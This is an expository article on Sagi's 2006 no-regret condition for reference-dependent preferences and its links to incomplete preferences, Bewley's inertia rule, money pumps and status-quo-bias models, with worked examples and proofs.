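# Sagi's anchored preference relations and incomplete preferences without regret

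## Before 2006: incomplete preferences, the status quo and money pumps

A person has *reference-dependent preferences* when their ranking of options depends on the option they already hold, called their *status quo* or reference point. In "Anchored preference relations" (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2006), the economist Jacob Sagi asked what follows if such a person never regrets a choice once the chosen option has become their new status quo. The answer bears on *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Economists and philosophers had argued about both kinds of preference for decades, partly because each seems to expose a person to a *money pump*, a sequence of trades that the person's preferences allow at every step but that leaves them worse off, by their own standards, than another available course would have.

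### Gaps in a ranking

The standard theory of choice assumes that the relation "at least as good as", written ≽, is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. It is transitive if x ≽ z whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z. A person strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and is indifferent between them when both hold. If neither holds, the person has a *preferential gap*, and completeness fails.

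Suppose a collector is choosing between a painting (A) and a violin (B). Let A+ be the painting together with $10, and A− the painting less a $10 fee. The collector prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but cannot rank the violin against any of the three. This differs from being indifferent between A and B. If the collector were indifferent, A+ ≻ A would imply A+ ≻ B, but the collector cannot rank A+ against B.

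In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) holds that this insensitivity to small changes distinguishes a gap from indifference, and concedes that without some such feature completeness would have no practical substance. Mandler (2009) showed in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* that the difference appears only over a series of trades, because swaps across a gap can lead to an inferior outcome, while swaps between equally good options never do.

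Robert Aumann questioned completeness in 1962. Hill (2016) reports in *Incomplete preferences and confidence* that Aumann doubted the axiom both as a description of people and as a standard of rationality. In one of Aumann's examples, recounted by Gustafsson, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is the likely prize, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. There need not be an exact probability at which they are indifferent and their preference flips. They may have no preference at all over a range of probabilities.

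But human limits alone do not refute the completeness axiom. Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so completeness does not require anyone to hold every ranking in their head, just as a calculator does not have to store every sum. This answers the worry about storage but not Aumann's example, because the cocoa drinker has made the comparison and still has no ranking.

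### Bewley's proposal

If people have gaps in their preferences, a theory must also explain what they do when they reach one. Truman Bewley offered an account in a 1986 paper that did not appear in a journal until 2002. According to Hill, Bewley kept every standard axiom of subjective expected utility (the theory that people weigh outcomes by their own probabilities) except completeness. He also replaced the single probability distribution with a set of them. Under the resulting *unanimity preference*, one option is better than another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

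A bet that Hill uses for another purpose shows how it works. A person wins $15 if a ball drawn from an urn is black and loses $10 if it is white. If the probability of black is p, the bet is worth 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10 dollars on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.4. Suppose the person's set of probabilities for black runs from 0.35 to 0.6. The bet's average value then ranges from −$1.25 to $5, so there is no unanimous verdict for taking or leaving it.

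Bewley filled the gap with an *inertia rule*, under which a person leaves the status quo only for something strictly better. The person therefore doesn't take the bet, or give it away if they already have it. Unanimity among utility functions works in the same way. The collector might find two valuations reasonable, one putting the painting at $500 and the violin at $300, and the other reversing the figures. Both valuations rank A+ above A and A above A−, but they rank the painting and the violin in opposite orders, so under the inertia rule the collector keeps whichever object they own.

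Hill objects to how Bewley's model handles stakes. The model keeps the independence axiom, which here implies that anyone who prefers the $15 bet to nothing must also prefer the same bet with every sum multiplied by 100,000. Hill finds it perfectly reasonable to accept the small bet and be undecided about the large one. If Hill is right, a fixed set of probabilities is too rigid to describe which options people can't compare, though Bewley's account of how they choose in those cases could still be right.

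### Rankings that move with the status quo

Behavioural economists found the same stubbornness in experiments. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, a 1991 column by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, describes an early study in which each participant received either a lottery ticket or $2 and was later offered a swap. Very few people switched, a pattern known as the *endowment effect*. The best-known version used coffee mugs. *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Incomparability?* reports that buyers would pay a median of $2.25 while owners wanted about $5, although the two groups were statistically indistinguishable.

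The usual explanation is *loss aversion*, meaning that giving up an object hurts more than acquiring it pleases. The ranking of mug and money then depends on which of them a person holds, so economists replace the single relation ≽ with a family of relations, one for each status quo r, where x ≽_r y means that x is at least as good as y when the person holds r. Koszegi and Rabin (2004), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, give these relations a simple form in which an option's utility is its ordinary consumption value plus a term for gains and losses. That term compares the option with the reference point good by good and counts losses more heavily.

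Loss aversion alone makes people trade less and cannot make them trade in a cycle. If every loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, a person accepts a trade only when it brings more gain than loss in consumption value. Each trade therefore raises the consumption value of their holdings, so they never return to the holdings they started with. But a cycle can arise if people also have diminishing sensitivity, so that a second unit gained or lost matters less than the first. Diminishing sensitivity is part of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, from which Koszegi and Rabin take the shape of their gain-loss term.

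Suppose a gain of n units adds √n to utility and a loss of n units subtracts 1.25√n. Consider three baskets of bread, cheese and wine, each with three units in all and the same consumption value:

| Basket | Bread | Cheese | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Moving from X to Y means gaining one unit of bread and one of cheese and losing two of wine. The net value is 1 + 1 − 1.25√2, or about +0.23, so the owner of X accepts. Once Y is the status quo, moving to Z also involves two single-unit gains and one two-unit loss, as does moving from Z back to X. In symbols, Y ≻_X X, Z ≻_Y Y and X ≻_Z Z. A dealer who charges a small enough fee at each step can run the cycle at a profit.

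Koszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their theory violates a "no-cycling" assumption found in a 2002 draft of Sagi's work and in a 2002 paper by Masatlioglu and Ok. Koszegi and Rabin aimed to describe behaviour, and they take the reference point to be a person's recent expectations, which need not change with every trade. The cycle above depends on each new basket immediately becoming the reference point.

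### Changing preferences or incomplete ones?

A person who refuses to trade away a mug might have preferences that change with ownership, or fixed but incomplete preferences. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, the economist Michael Mandler (2004) objects that the first explanation treats one person with different endowments as a set of distinct agents. Many claims about their preferences then cannot be tested, and nobody can judge whether a trade left the person better or worse off. On the second explanation, keeping the status quo serves the person's interests, and there is no reason to expect the habit to fade. The objection is strongest when rankings may vary with the status quo in any way, and Sagi's no-regret condition limits that variation.

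Buying and selling prices do not distinguish incomplete preferences from loss aversion, because both predict that people will ask more to sell a good than they would pay to buy it. A cautious person who finds every value between $2.25 and $5 reasonable for a mug will buy only below $2.25 and sell only above $5. *Caution and Reference Effects* (2024) shows more generally that any uncertainty about the trade-off between a good and money, combined with caution, pushes the selling price above the buying price, even if utilities treat gains and losses symmetrically. *Choices without preferences* (2025) extends the incomplete-preference approach to other supposed anomalies, including the sunk cost effect.

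### Souring and sweetening

Mandler's defence depends on whether gaps in a person's preferences harm that person. Two short sequences of offers test this, and in both the collector starts with the painting, A.

In the *single-souring pump*, a dealer offers a collector the violin B for the painting A. B is not worse than A, so a collector willing to accept anything that is not worse may agree. The dealer then offers A−, the painting less $10, for the violin. A− is not worse than B, so the collector may agree again and end up with A− after starting with A.

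In the *single-sweetening pump*, the dealer again offers B for A, but anyone who accepts can then exchange B for A+. A collector who refuses the first trade keeps A and misses the chance to get A+, which they prefer to A. The collector loses no money, so this would not count as a money pump on Gustafsson's narrower definition, under which a pumped agent pays for something they could have kept for free.

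The inertia rule blocks the souring pump at the opening offer, since the violin is not strictly better than the painting. *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2013) cites Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) for the idea that agents who take account of their past decisions might avoid money pumps. The introduction to Mandler's 2025 book *Economics without Preferences* explains the intransitivity. A collector who follows the inertia rule keeps whichever of A and B they own, and likewise for A− and B. An observer who equates choice with preference will record indifference in both cases and a strict preference for A over A−, and will conclude that the collector is inconsistent. But the collector's judgments of what is better are transitive. Only the choices look intransitive, and their pattern keeps the collector from ending up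 with A−.

The protection is easy to prove. Suppose an agent has transitive preferences, accepts every offer that is strictly better than their current holding, and refuses all others. Each trade is an improvement, so the final holding is at least as good as everything they held before. It also cannot be worse than anything they refused. If a refused option were better than the final holding, it would also have been better than the holding at the time of the offer, and the agent would have accepted it.

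If harm means ending up with something worse than what one held or was offered, this supports Mandler's claim in *The Rationality of Choice* (2025) that agents can avoid harm by keeping the status quo unless something unambiguously better comes along. In the *Introduction*, Mandler makes the stronger claim that such an agent will never end up with an option worse than one a different trading strategy could have reached. The sweetening pump is a counterexample whenever the agent can get to A+ only by first trading for B.

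### Gustafsson's money pump for completeness

Gustafsson later built a stronger case against gaps. The souring pump is a weak weapon, Gustafsson grants, because nothing forces the collector to give up the violin for A−, and the dealer may simply end up having swapped a violin for a painting. A collector who foresees both offers should also decline the violin: accepting it can lead to something worse than A and to nothing better. Gustafsson turns this precaution against the collector. The new sequence needs B−, a slightly worse version of the violin, and A−−, a slightly worse version of A−. The collector starts with A and knows all the offers in advance:

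1. Take A−, or go on.
2. Take A−−, or go on.
3. Take B, or go on.
4. Choose between A and B−.

The collector can reason backwards from step 4, where they have a gap between A and B− and might pick either. Going on at step 3 therefore risks B−, which is worse than B, and offers nothing better than B, so a cautious collector would take B. Step 2 then amounts to a choice between A−− and B, which is another gap, and either might happen. So going on at step 1 risks A−− and offers nothing better than A−. Caution requires the collector to take A− at step 1, paying $10 for a painting they could have kept for free.

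The argument assumes that whether a choice is rational at some point in a sequence depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this assumption Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson's reason for it is that options already passed up are sunk costs. A collector who holds the violin can no longer keep A, so having once owned A gives them no reason to refuse A−.

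Without separability, the pump can fail. Someone who follows the inertia rule and still owns the painting at step 4 will keep it. Foreseeing this, they decline every earlier offer and finish with A. Gustafsson considers a similar agent, who is certain of following a tie-breaking rule at a later gap, and answers that certainty is not enough, because the rule would have to make the other choice irrational and separability forbids that. Whether this answer defeats the inertia rule depends on how one reads separability. What a person owns now could count as part of the situation they face rather than as history. On Gustafsson's stricter reading, only the agent's preference between the options still available should guide the choice, and across a gap there is no such preference.

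## 2006: Sagi's condition, the models it excludes and those it allows

Sagi's paper continues work from a doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, *Partial ordering of risky choices*. The thesis based a theory of choice between gambles on a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs of options unranked. The theory allowed for status quo bias (the tendency to stay with what one has) and violations of the independence axiom.

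### The condition

Sagi (2006), in *Anchored preference relations*, considers a simple sequence of events. A person chooses between two options, the chosen option becomes their new status quo, and they then wish they had taken the other one. The *no-regret condition* rules this out:

> If x ≽_r y for some status quo r, then x ≽_x y.

Anyone who finds x at least as good as y from some starting point r must still do so once they hold x. The same goes for strict preference, so x ≻_r y implies x ≻_x y.

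Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior*, write Sagi's condition the other way round, requiring that someone who strictly prefers y to x when holding x also strictly prefers y to x from every other status quo. The two versions are equivalent when each ranking is complete. Suppose y ≻_x x, but from some r the person finds x at least as good as y. They could then choose x from r and immediately want y, which is the regret the condition forbids.

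Apesteguia and Ballester's version makes it easy to see why the condition rules out cycles like the one with the baskets of bread, cheese and wine. In that cycle, Y ≻_X X, Z ≻_Y Y and X ≻_Z Z. Under the no-regret condition, someone whose status quo is X would have to rank Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z, which is impossible if the ranking is transitive.

Other economists have used closely related conditions. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, assumes that a person willing to trade f for g must strictly prefer g to f once they hold g. This breaks every tie in favour of the status quo, whereas Sagi's condition, as Apesteguia and Ballester state it, lets a person be indifferent between what they hold and something else.

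Economists more often use the word "regret" for a feeling about how things turned out. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, define it as the gap between what a person gets and what they believe they would have got by choosing differently. Someone who turns down a lottery ticket and later learns that it won has regret in this sense. When someone has regret in Sagi's sense, only their status quo has changed; they have learned nothing new and no gamble has paid out.

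### A regretted choice

Diminishing sensitivity, which produced the cycle of baskets, can also produce regret when there is no cycle. Suppose a farmer values grain and oil by comparing them with what they already own. A gain of z units of either good adds √z to the score, a loss of z units subtracts 2√z, and the farmer adds up the results for the two goods. The farmer starts with neither good and can choose one of two baskets:

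- a: 100 kilos of grain and 1 litre of oil
- b: 100.5 kilos of grain and 0.9 litres of oil

If the farmer starts with nothing, a scores √100 + √1 = 11 and b scores √100.5 + √0.9, or about 10.97, so the farmer takes a. Once a is the status quo, moving to b would mean gaining half a kilo of grain and giving up a tenth of a litre of oil, for a score of √0.5 − 2√0.1, or about +0.07. Staying with a scores 0, so the farmer now prefers b and regrets choosing a.

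This happens because owning a changes the farmer's exchange rate between the goods. When the farmer owns nothing, the hundredth kilo of grain adds very little, so near basket a the farmer would want about 10 kilos for each litre of oil given up. Once the farmer owns a, the farmer measures small changes from a, so they start from zero, and 4 kilos per litre are enough because √(4t) = 2√t. Switching from a to b gives 5 kilos per litre, which is enough only once the farmer owns a.

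Every swap this farmer accepts raises the sum "kilos of grain plus four times litres of oil", so a dealer can never lead them through a series of swaps back to a basket they gave up. The farmer would also pass a test by Giraud, which Apesteguia and Ballester discuss. It requires only that someone willing to trade y for x does not then strictly prefer y. Sagi's condition is stricter because it also compares x and y from a third position, in this case from owning nothing.

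A dealer can still exploit the farmer. After the farmer has chosen a, the dealer offers b minus 0.05 kilos of grain. The score is √0.45 − 2√0.1, or about +0.04, so the farmer accepts and ends up with less than basket b, which they could have had at the start. This is a money pump without a cycle, but it relies on the farmer not foreseeing how the first choice will change their preferences. Apesteguia and Ballester assume the same short-sightedness when they study sequences of choices.

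### Cumulative prospect theory

Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, is the most widely used model of reference-dependent choice between gambles. In this model, people evaluate each outcome as a gain or a loss, with diminishing sensitivity and extra weight on losses. They also replace probabilities with decision weights, which typically exaggerate small chances of extreme outcomes. Sagi found that the theory violates the no-regret condition. According to *Caution and Reference Effects*, his result concerns one specific extension of the theory, in which the status quo can be a gamble.

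But a violation can arise even if every status quo is a sure sum of money. The farmer's value function provides an example when probabilities are undistorted, which the theory permits as a special case. A person with nothing chooses between $100 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $100.80 and a 10% chance of $90. The sure sum scores √100 = 10. The gamble scores 0.9√100.80 + 0.1√90, or about 9.98, so the person takes the $100.

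With $100 as the status quo, the gamble becomes a 90% chance of gaining 80 cents and a 10% chance of losing $10. Its score is 0.9√0.80 − 0.1 × 2√10, or about +0.17. The person now wants to swap their $100 for a gamble worth $99.72 on average.

The square-root curve is almost straight between $90 and $100.80 when measured from zero, so the person weighs the 80 cents and the $10 roughly in proportion. When measured from $100, the curve is steepest for the first few cents, so the possible loss, which is 12.5 times the possible gain, counts only about seven times as much, even with the extra weight on losses. The gain outweighs the loss because it is nine times as likely.

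The problem persists with realistic decision weights. With the parameters Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a person with nothing prefers $1,000 to a gamble with a 99% chance of $1,000.85 and a 1% chance of $990. Once they have the $1,000, they prefer the gamble.

### Why smooth preferences fail

Sagi's other negative result covers a much larger group of models. An *indifference surface* is a set of options a person finds equally good, and with two goods it is a curve. Sagi shows that a reference-dependent theory violates the condition if all these surfaces are smooth and the preferences are *locally non-satiated*, which means that every option has a better one close by.

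Smoothness matters because a smooth curve has only one slope at each point, so from a given status quo, the person has a single exchange rate at each basket for small swaps in either direction. Suppose the rate at basket x is 2 kilos of grain per litre of oil when the status quo is r, and 3 kilos when it is s. What could the rate be when the status quo is x itself?

Suppose the person's rate at x is 2.5 kilos of grain per litre of oil. From s, they prefer x to a nearby basket with slightly less oil and 2.7 kilos more grain per litre lost, because they want 3. Once they hold x, they want only 2.5, so they regret the choice. A rate of 3 at x avoids this but leads to regret from r. From r, the person prefers x to a nearby basket with slightly more oil and 2.5 kilos less grain per litre gained, because they would give up at most 2. Once they hold x, they would give up as much as 3, so they again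 regret the choice. No single rate at x prevents regret from both starting points.

The general argument, reconstructed here and perhaps different from Sagi's own proof, works for any number of goods. Let L_r(x) be the set of options that rank no higher than x from status quo r. The no-regret condition requires L_r(x) to lie inside L_x(x), the corresponding set when x is the status quo. Because better options lie arbitrarily close to x, x is on the boundary of both sets. If these smooth boundaries had different tangents at x, they would cross there, and part of L_r(x) would lie outside L_x(x). The boundaries therefore share a tangent at x, whatever r is.

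If this is true at every x, the indifference surfaces have the same slopes from every status quo. When more of each good is always better, the same slopes give the same surfaces and the same ranking, so the person's preferences do not depend on the status quo.

So reference-dependent preferences can satisfy the condition only if some of their indifference surfaces have kinks. Someone holding x might demand at least 3 kilos of grain for a litre of oil but give no more than 2 kilos to get one. The rates from both r and s fall between 2 and 3 kilos, and neither choice leads to regret. Sagi cites several earlier papers on kinks in preferences over lotteries.

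But a kink alone does not satisfy Sagi's condition. The farmer has one at basket a, where they demand 4 kilos to give up a litre and will give up at most a quarter of a kilo to get one. The rate that applies when they start from nothing, 10 kilos per litre, lies outside that range. *Caution and Reference Effects* describes Sagi's condition as also requiring a form of local linearity. The farmer's case suggests why, since the curvature of the square root pushes the exchange rate from 4 to 10.

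### A family of models that passes

If we drop the square roots but keep the farmer's aversion to losses, each unit gained adds 1 and each unit lost subtracts 2. The exchange rate at any basket, from any status quo, then lies between half a kilo and 2 kilos per litre. The kink at the farmer's own holdings covers exactly that range, so the regret disappears.

This version of loss aversion belongs to a larger family. A change of z units in one good now scores z or 2z, whichever is smaller. The total score is therefore the lowest of the four totals the farmer can get by giving each good a weight of 1 or 2. The farmer judges each change as if by the least favourable of four valuations of grain and oil.

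More generally, let U be a finite set of valuations, each of which assigns a number u(y) to every option y. A person with status quo r gives y the score

> V_r(y) = the minimum, over all u in U, of u(y) − u(r),

and ranks options by this score. In other words, they judge each option by the smallest gain over r that any of their valuations assigns to it. The status quo always scores zero.

Every model in this family satisfies the no-regret condition:

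1. Suppose x ≽_r y, so that V_r(x) ≥ V_r(y).
2. Let u* be a valuation that gives y its smallest gain over r, so that V_r(y) = u*(y) − u*(r).
3. The gain of x under u* is at least as large as its smallest gain. So u*(x) − u*(r) ≥ V_r(x) ≥ V_r(y) = u*(y) − u*(r), and therefore u*(x) ≥ u*(y).
4. When the person holds x, the score of y is at most u*(y) − u*(x), which is zero or less. Since x scores exactly zero, x ≽_x y.

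If the person strictly prefers x to y from r, then V_r(x) > V_r(y), and the same steps show that x ≻_x y.

The proof requires only that each valuation give an option the same number whatever the person holds. The options can therefore be gambles and the numbers their expected utilities. The numbers could even include distorted probabilities, so probability weighting does not by itself cause regret. In the $100 example, regret arises because the value function is curved and moves with the status quo.

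Sagi showed that the condition allows a non-trivial class of reference-dependent preferences. According to *Caution and Reference Effects*, the conclusion of Sagi's paper mentions a model that satisfies the condition, in which a person uses the least favourable of many utility functions and also distorts probabilities. A working-paper version weakens the independence axiom to derive a model without the distortion. People in that model favour the status quo and dislike losses to some degree, but they do not show the certainty effect, the extra appeal of sure outcomes. The minimum-gain formula above is a simple illustration of a similar model and may not match Sagi's representation exactly.

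The collector who values the painting at $500 and the violin at $300, or the other way round, is an example of such a person. Suppose there is also a worn violin, worth nothing on the first valuation and $200 on the second. The table gives the minimum-gain scores of three options from five starting points.

| Status quo | Painting | Violin | $400 in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 300 | 400 |
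| Worn violin | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Painting | 0 | −200 | −100 |
| Violin | −200 | 0 | −100 |
| $400 in cash | −100 | −100 | 0 |

A collector who starts with nothing prefers $400 to the painting, because the painting might be worth only $300. Once they own the painting, they refuse to sell it for $400, because it might be worth $500. Their preference changes with what they own, but they don't regret their choices. If they start with nothing and take the cash, they are content to keep it, and if they trade the worn violin for the better one, they keep that too.

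Real people may not satisfy the condition. In *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2013) discuss a form of the attraction effect in which someone holding z chooses x over y, but would choose y over x once they held x. The no-regret condition forbids this. In a related example of theirs, a person's current job in New York affects how they compare offers from Boston and San Diego. Such a person might choose Boston because it keeps them on the East Coast, then find San Diego more attractive once they live in Boston. This seems plausible, and Masatlioglu and Ok adopt a weaker axiom partly to allow it.

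They also warn that a stronger status quo bias axiom, close to Sagi's condition, would prevent the status quo from acting as a reference point in their model. This result comes from combining the axiom with their other assumptions, and the no-regret condition does not imply it. All three options in the table are better than both nothing and the worn violin, but the collector still ranks the cash first when starting with nothing and the better violin first when starting with the worn one.

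## 2006 to 2014: from no regret to incomplete preferences, and the models that followed

The collector with two valuations can rank the painting, the violin and $400 in cash from any starting point, so none of their rankings has a gap. Yet they won't trade the painting for the violin or the violin for the painting, and adding $10 to either one doesn't change this. The gap appears only when we combine the collector's choices from different starting points.

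### The switching relation

Say that y stands above x in the *switching relation* if a person holding x would strictly prefer to move to y, or y ≻_x x. The relation takes from each ranking only the comparisons between the status quo and its alternatives. If every ranking is complete and transitive and the no-regret condition holds, the switching relation is transitive:

1. Suppose y ≻_x x and z ≻_y y. We want to show that z ≻_x x.
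2. If z ≻_x x is false, then x ≽_x z, because the ranking from x is complete.
3. Since y ≻_x x and x ≽_x z, transitivity gives y ≻_x z.
4. By the no-regret condition, y ≽_y z. This contradicts z ≻_y y.

No option stands above itself, so a series of strict switches can never lead back to its starting point. But there may be two options where neither stands above the other, as with the painting and the violin. The switching relation is therefore a transitive preference that may be incomplete, even though it comes from complete rankings.

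The proof needs transitive rankings. Someone who always ranks tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea trades in a circle, yet satisfies the no-regret condition trivially because their ranking never changes. The proof uses completeness only at step 2. Without it, a person holding x may be unable to compare x with z, and may refuse to trade x for z even though they would trade x for y and then y for z.

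Bleichrodt (2006), in *Prospect Theory with Reference Points in the Opportunity Set*, objects to assuming complete rankings. Suppose a patient's current treatment gives 10 more years of life if they have disease A and 15 if they have disease B. One new treatment gives 8 and 12 years, and another gives 10 and 9. The patient can always keep the current treatment and always will, so their choices never reveal how they rank the two new ones. Bleichrodt therefore leaves pairs below the status quo unranked. This objection does not affect the proof, because each comparison in it involves the current holding or something better.

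Sagi's abstract contains no result about transitivity or incompleteness, so the result proved here is best read as a consequence of the condition, not as Sagi's theorem. The proof also derives a partial order, which Sagi's thesis used as a starting point.

### What a chain of choices guarantees

A stronger result covers choices from larger menus and moves between equally good options. Suppose a person chooses from a series of menus, each including their current holding, and always takes something they rank at least as high as everything else on the menu. Then, judging from their final holding, they rank it at least as high as everything they gave up or turned down.

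To see why, suppose the claim is true up to the point when the person holds x, so x ≽_x w for every option w they have passed over. They now choose y from a new menu. Because they could have kept x, y ≽_x x, and by transitivity y ≽_x w. The no-regret condition then implies y ≽_y w. The condition also applies directly to the other options on the new menu, so the claim is still true when the person holds y.

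This argument does not require completeness, so even someone whose rankings have gaps cannot go round a cycle of strict switches. They would have to end by strictly preferring something they had already given up. The result also rules out what happened to the farmer, who turned down basket b and later accepted the same basket with less grain.

The guarantee fails if someone forces the person to exchange what they hold. It also covers only options that appear on a menu, so it gives no protection in the single-sweetening pump, where a collector who keeps the painting is never offered A+.

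### Unanimity from smallest gains

For the minimum-gain family, the switching relation has a familiar form. The status quo x always scores zero, so a person strictly prefers to switch to y exactly when the smallest gain u(y) − u(x) is positive:

> y ≻_x x if and only if u(y) > u(x) for every u in U.

This is a unanimity preference, and the person follows Bewley's inertia rule.

The agreement with Bewley covers only the decision to leave the status quo. Someone who owns the worn violin can improve on it by taking either the painting or the better violin, but the two valuations rank these options differently. Unanimity therefore doesn't settle which to take, while the minimum-gain score favours the better violin.

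With finitely many options, the connection also holds in the other direction. Masatlioglu and Ok use a standard fact of order theory, that a partial order ranks one option above another exactly when all its complete extensions do. For example, if A+ ≻ A ≻ A− and the violin B is unranked against all three, two complete orders are enough to reproduce this preference, one with B at the top and one with B at the bottom. If we number the places in each order and treat the numbers as valuations, the minimum-gain formula gives a family of complete rankings that satisfies Sagi's condition and has exactly the original preference as its switching relation.

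On a finite set, anyone who satisfies the no-regret condition decides whether to leave the status quo as if they had transitive, incomplete preferences and followed the inertia rule. Conversely, if someone has such preferences and follows that rule, some family of complete rankings without regret produces the same decisions. Offering the person one swap at a time therefore cannot show which description is right.

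### Ortoleva: from status quo bias to many priors

Ortoleva used this construction in a theory of choice under uncertainty, published in 2010. The theory begins with one complete ranking for each status quo and another for when there is none. Its central axiom makes anyone willing to move from f to g strictly prefer g once they hold it, and Ortoleva writes that this corresponds to Sagi's condition. Four other axioms complete the list:

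- People accept an alternative that is better in every possible state of the world.
- Their preferences are continuous.
- Mixing the status quo and an alternative with the same third gamble does not change whether they switch.
- The status quo does not affect how they rank two options that both beat it.

From these axioms Ortoleva derives a utility function and a set of probability distributions, or *priors*. People leave the status quo only for an option whose expected utility is at least as high under every prior and higher under at least one. If several options qualify, they choose among them with the same ranking they would use without a status quo. In the proof, Ortoleva defines "f is better than g" as f ≻_g g, the switching relation, and applies Bewley's theorem to it. Ortoleva thus derives incomplete preferences from a bias towards the status quo, whereas Bewley had assumed both incomplete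 preferences and inertia.

Suppose a bond pays $100 for certain, and a stock pays $150 in good times and $50 in bad times. Analysts put the chance of good times at one half, so both pay $100 on average. In the model, an investor who cares only about average returns would use the analysts' estimate if they had no status quo. But this investor's status quo is to keep their money, and their priors for good times run from 0.4 to 0.6. Under the most pessimistic prior, the stock pays $90 on average, so they will not pay more than $90 for it. If the bond sells for $95, it returns about 5%, while the stock must return at least 11% on average, by the analysts' estimate, before the investor will buy it. An economist who ignored the status quo would conclude that the investor dislikes risk.

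### Masatlioglu and Ok: acceptable options

In *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005), which Sagi cites, Masatlioglu and Ok had already developed a related theory based on choices instead of rankings. Their main axiom requires that if someone would choose y from a menu when x is their status quo, they would choose y alone from that menu when y is their status quo. With finitely many options, people who satisfy this and the other axioms act as if they had a list of criteria, ruled out any option that did worse than the status quo on any of them, and chose the remaining option with the best overall score.

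Minimum-gain agents and these agents can leave the status quo under the same conditions but choose different alternatives. Suppose the collector's criteria are the two valuations, and the overall score is their sum. The painting, the better violin and $400 in cash each score $800, so these agents are indifferent among them whether they start with the worn violin or with nothing. Under the minimum-gain rule, an owner of the worn violin prefers the better violin, while someone who starts with nothing prefers the cash.

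Masatlioglu and Ok later published a more general model that relaxes the main axiom. Each status quo x has a set Q(x) of acceptable options, and people choose the option in Q(x) with the highest utility, using the same utility function whatever they hold. Since a strict switch always raises utility, they cannot trade in a cycle. But acceptability need not be transitive, so y may be acceptable from x, and z from y, even though z is not acceptable from x.

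That freedom can leave a person worse off. The New Yorker with offers from Boston and San Diego might find San Diego acceptable only after moving to Boston. If the San Diego firm has meanwhile cut its offer by $5,000, the New Yorker may then accept a worse version of a job they turned down. Restoring the stronger axiom makes the sets transitive and prevents this. The proof resembles the one for the switching relation. A person who stopped at y when z was available would have to stay at y once they held it, but this contradicts their willingness to move on to z.

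Masatlioglu and Ok cite Sagi's paper both as one that adopts a version of their weaker status quo bias axiom and as a model of choice by several criteria. They also credit Sagi with first finding that loss-aversion models can imply that people want to give up what they have just chosen. They attribute this to the kinks in these models' indifference curves, which is hard to reconcile with Sagi's result that smooth surfaces violate the no-regret condition. Their own analysis suggests that the cause is diminishing sensitivity, since they find that the standard loss-aversion model always respects status quo bias only if it is linear in gains and losses, and this linear version still has kinks.

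Other authors have loosened the rule for leaving the status quo. Gürsel Tapkı's (2007) *Revealed incomplete preferences under status-quo bias* allows people to be both biased towards the status quo and indecisive. In Riella and Teper's (2014) *Probabilistic dominance and status quo bias*, people accept an alternative only if the chance of a severe loss relative to the status quo is low enough. Unanimity and ordinary expected utility are both special cases of this rule.

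A rule of this kind can reintroduce regret. Take ten equally likely states and suppose someone tolerates at most a 10% chance of losing $100 or more. They hold $100 and can swap it for one of two gambles. The first pays nothing in state 1 and $150 otherwise. The second pays nothing in states 1 and 2 and $220 otherwise. The second carries a 20% chance of losing the $100, so they choose the first. Once they hold the first, switching to the second loses $100 or more only in state 2, which has a 10% chance, so they now want the gamble they rejected.

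### Indecision, habit or the cost of switching?

All these models infer preferences from a person's reluctance to switch, but that reluctance may not come from incomplete preferences. Suppose someone values a mug at exactly $3.62 and finds any trade as unpleasant as losing $1.37. They will buy only below $2.25 and sell only above $4.99, much like the cautious person who finds every value between $2.25 and $5 reasonable. Their rankings are complete and transitive, and they satisfy the no-regret condition because holding an option only improves its position against the others. Their switching relation has gaps even though they know exactly what the mug is worth to them.

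Masatlioglu and Ok accept that their model can describe switching costs, which economists often use to explain why consumers stay with a product. In *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, Gal argues that people need a motive to act, and that when their preferences are fuzzy they often have no clear motive to change. On this account, inertia explains the endowment effect without loss aversion.

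The difference matters for whether keeping the mug harms its owner. If owners cannot say which option is better, an observer has no grounds for calling their choice a mistake. But if they are merely used to the mug, they may be turning down trades that would benefit them. One test is to offer them an identical mug plus 50 cents in exchange for their own. The swap is better on every reasonable valuation, so someone with incomplete preferences should accept it, while someone with a switching cost of $1.37 should refuse.

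Experiments suggest that neither a fixed switching cost nor Bewley's model fully explains status quo bias. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* reports a bias only when one option had known probabilities and the other did not. A fixed switching cost would produce a bias in every pairing, and Bewley's model does not predict this pattern either. The paper suggests that people may hold on to the status quo more when the alternative is unlike it.

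Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed how an observer can distinguish indecision from indifference using choices alone. Suppose we know every option a person would be willing to choose from each menu, and they would take either the painting A or the violin B when offered both. We then offer A+, the painting with $10, because a small improvement would break indifference but may not resolve indecision. If they would choose only A+ when offered A and A+, but would take either option when offered A+ and B, they are indecisive between A and B.

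Such a person violates the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, a standard consistency condition on choice. They would choose A when B is available, yet from a menu of A, A+ and B they would choose A+ or B and never A. Eliaz and Ok's weaker axiom allows a person to reject an option as long as they would choose another option from the same menu and never choose the rejected one when that other option is available. It permits the rejection of A here because the person never chooses A when A+ is available.

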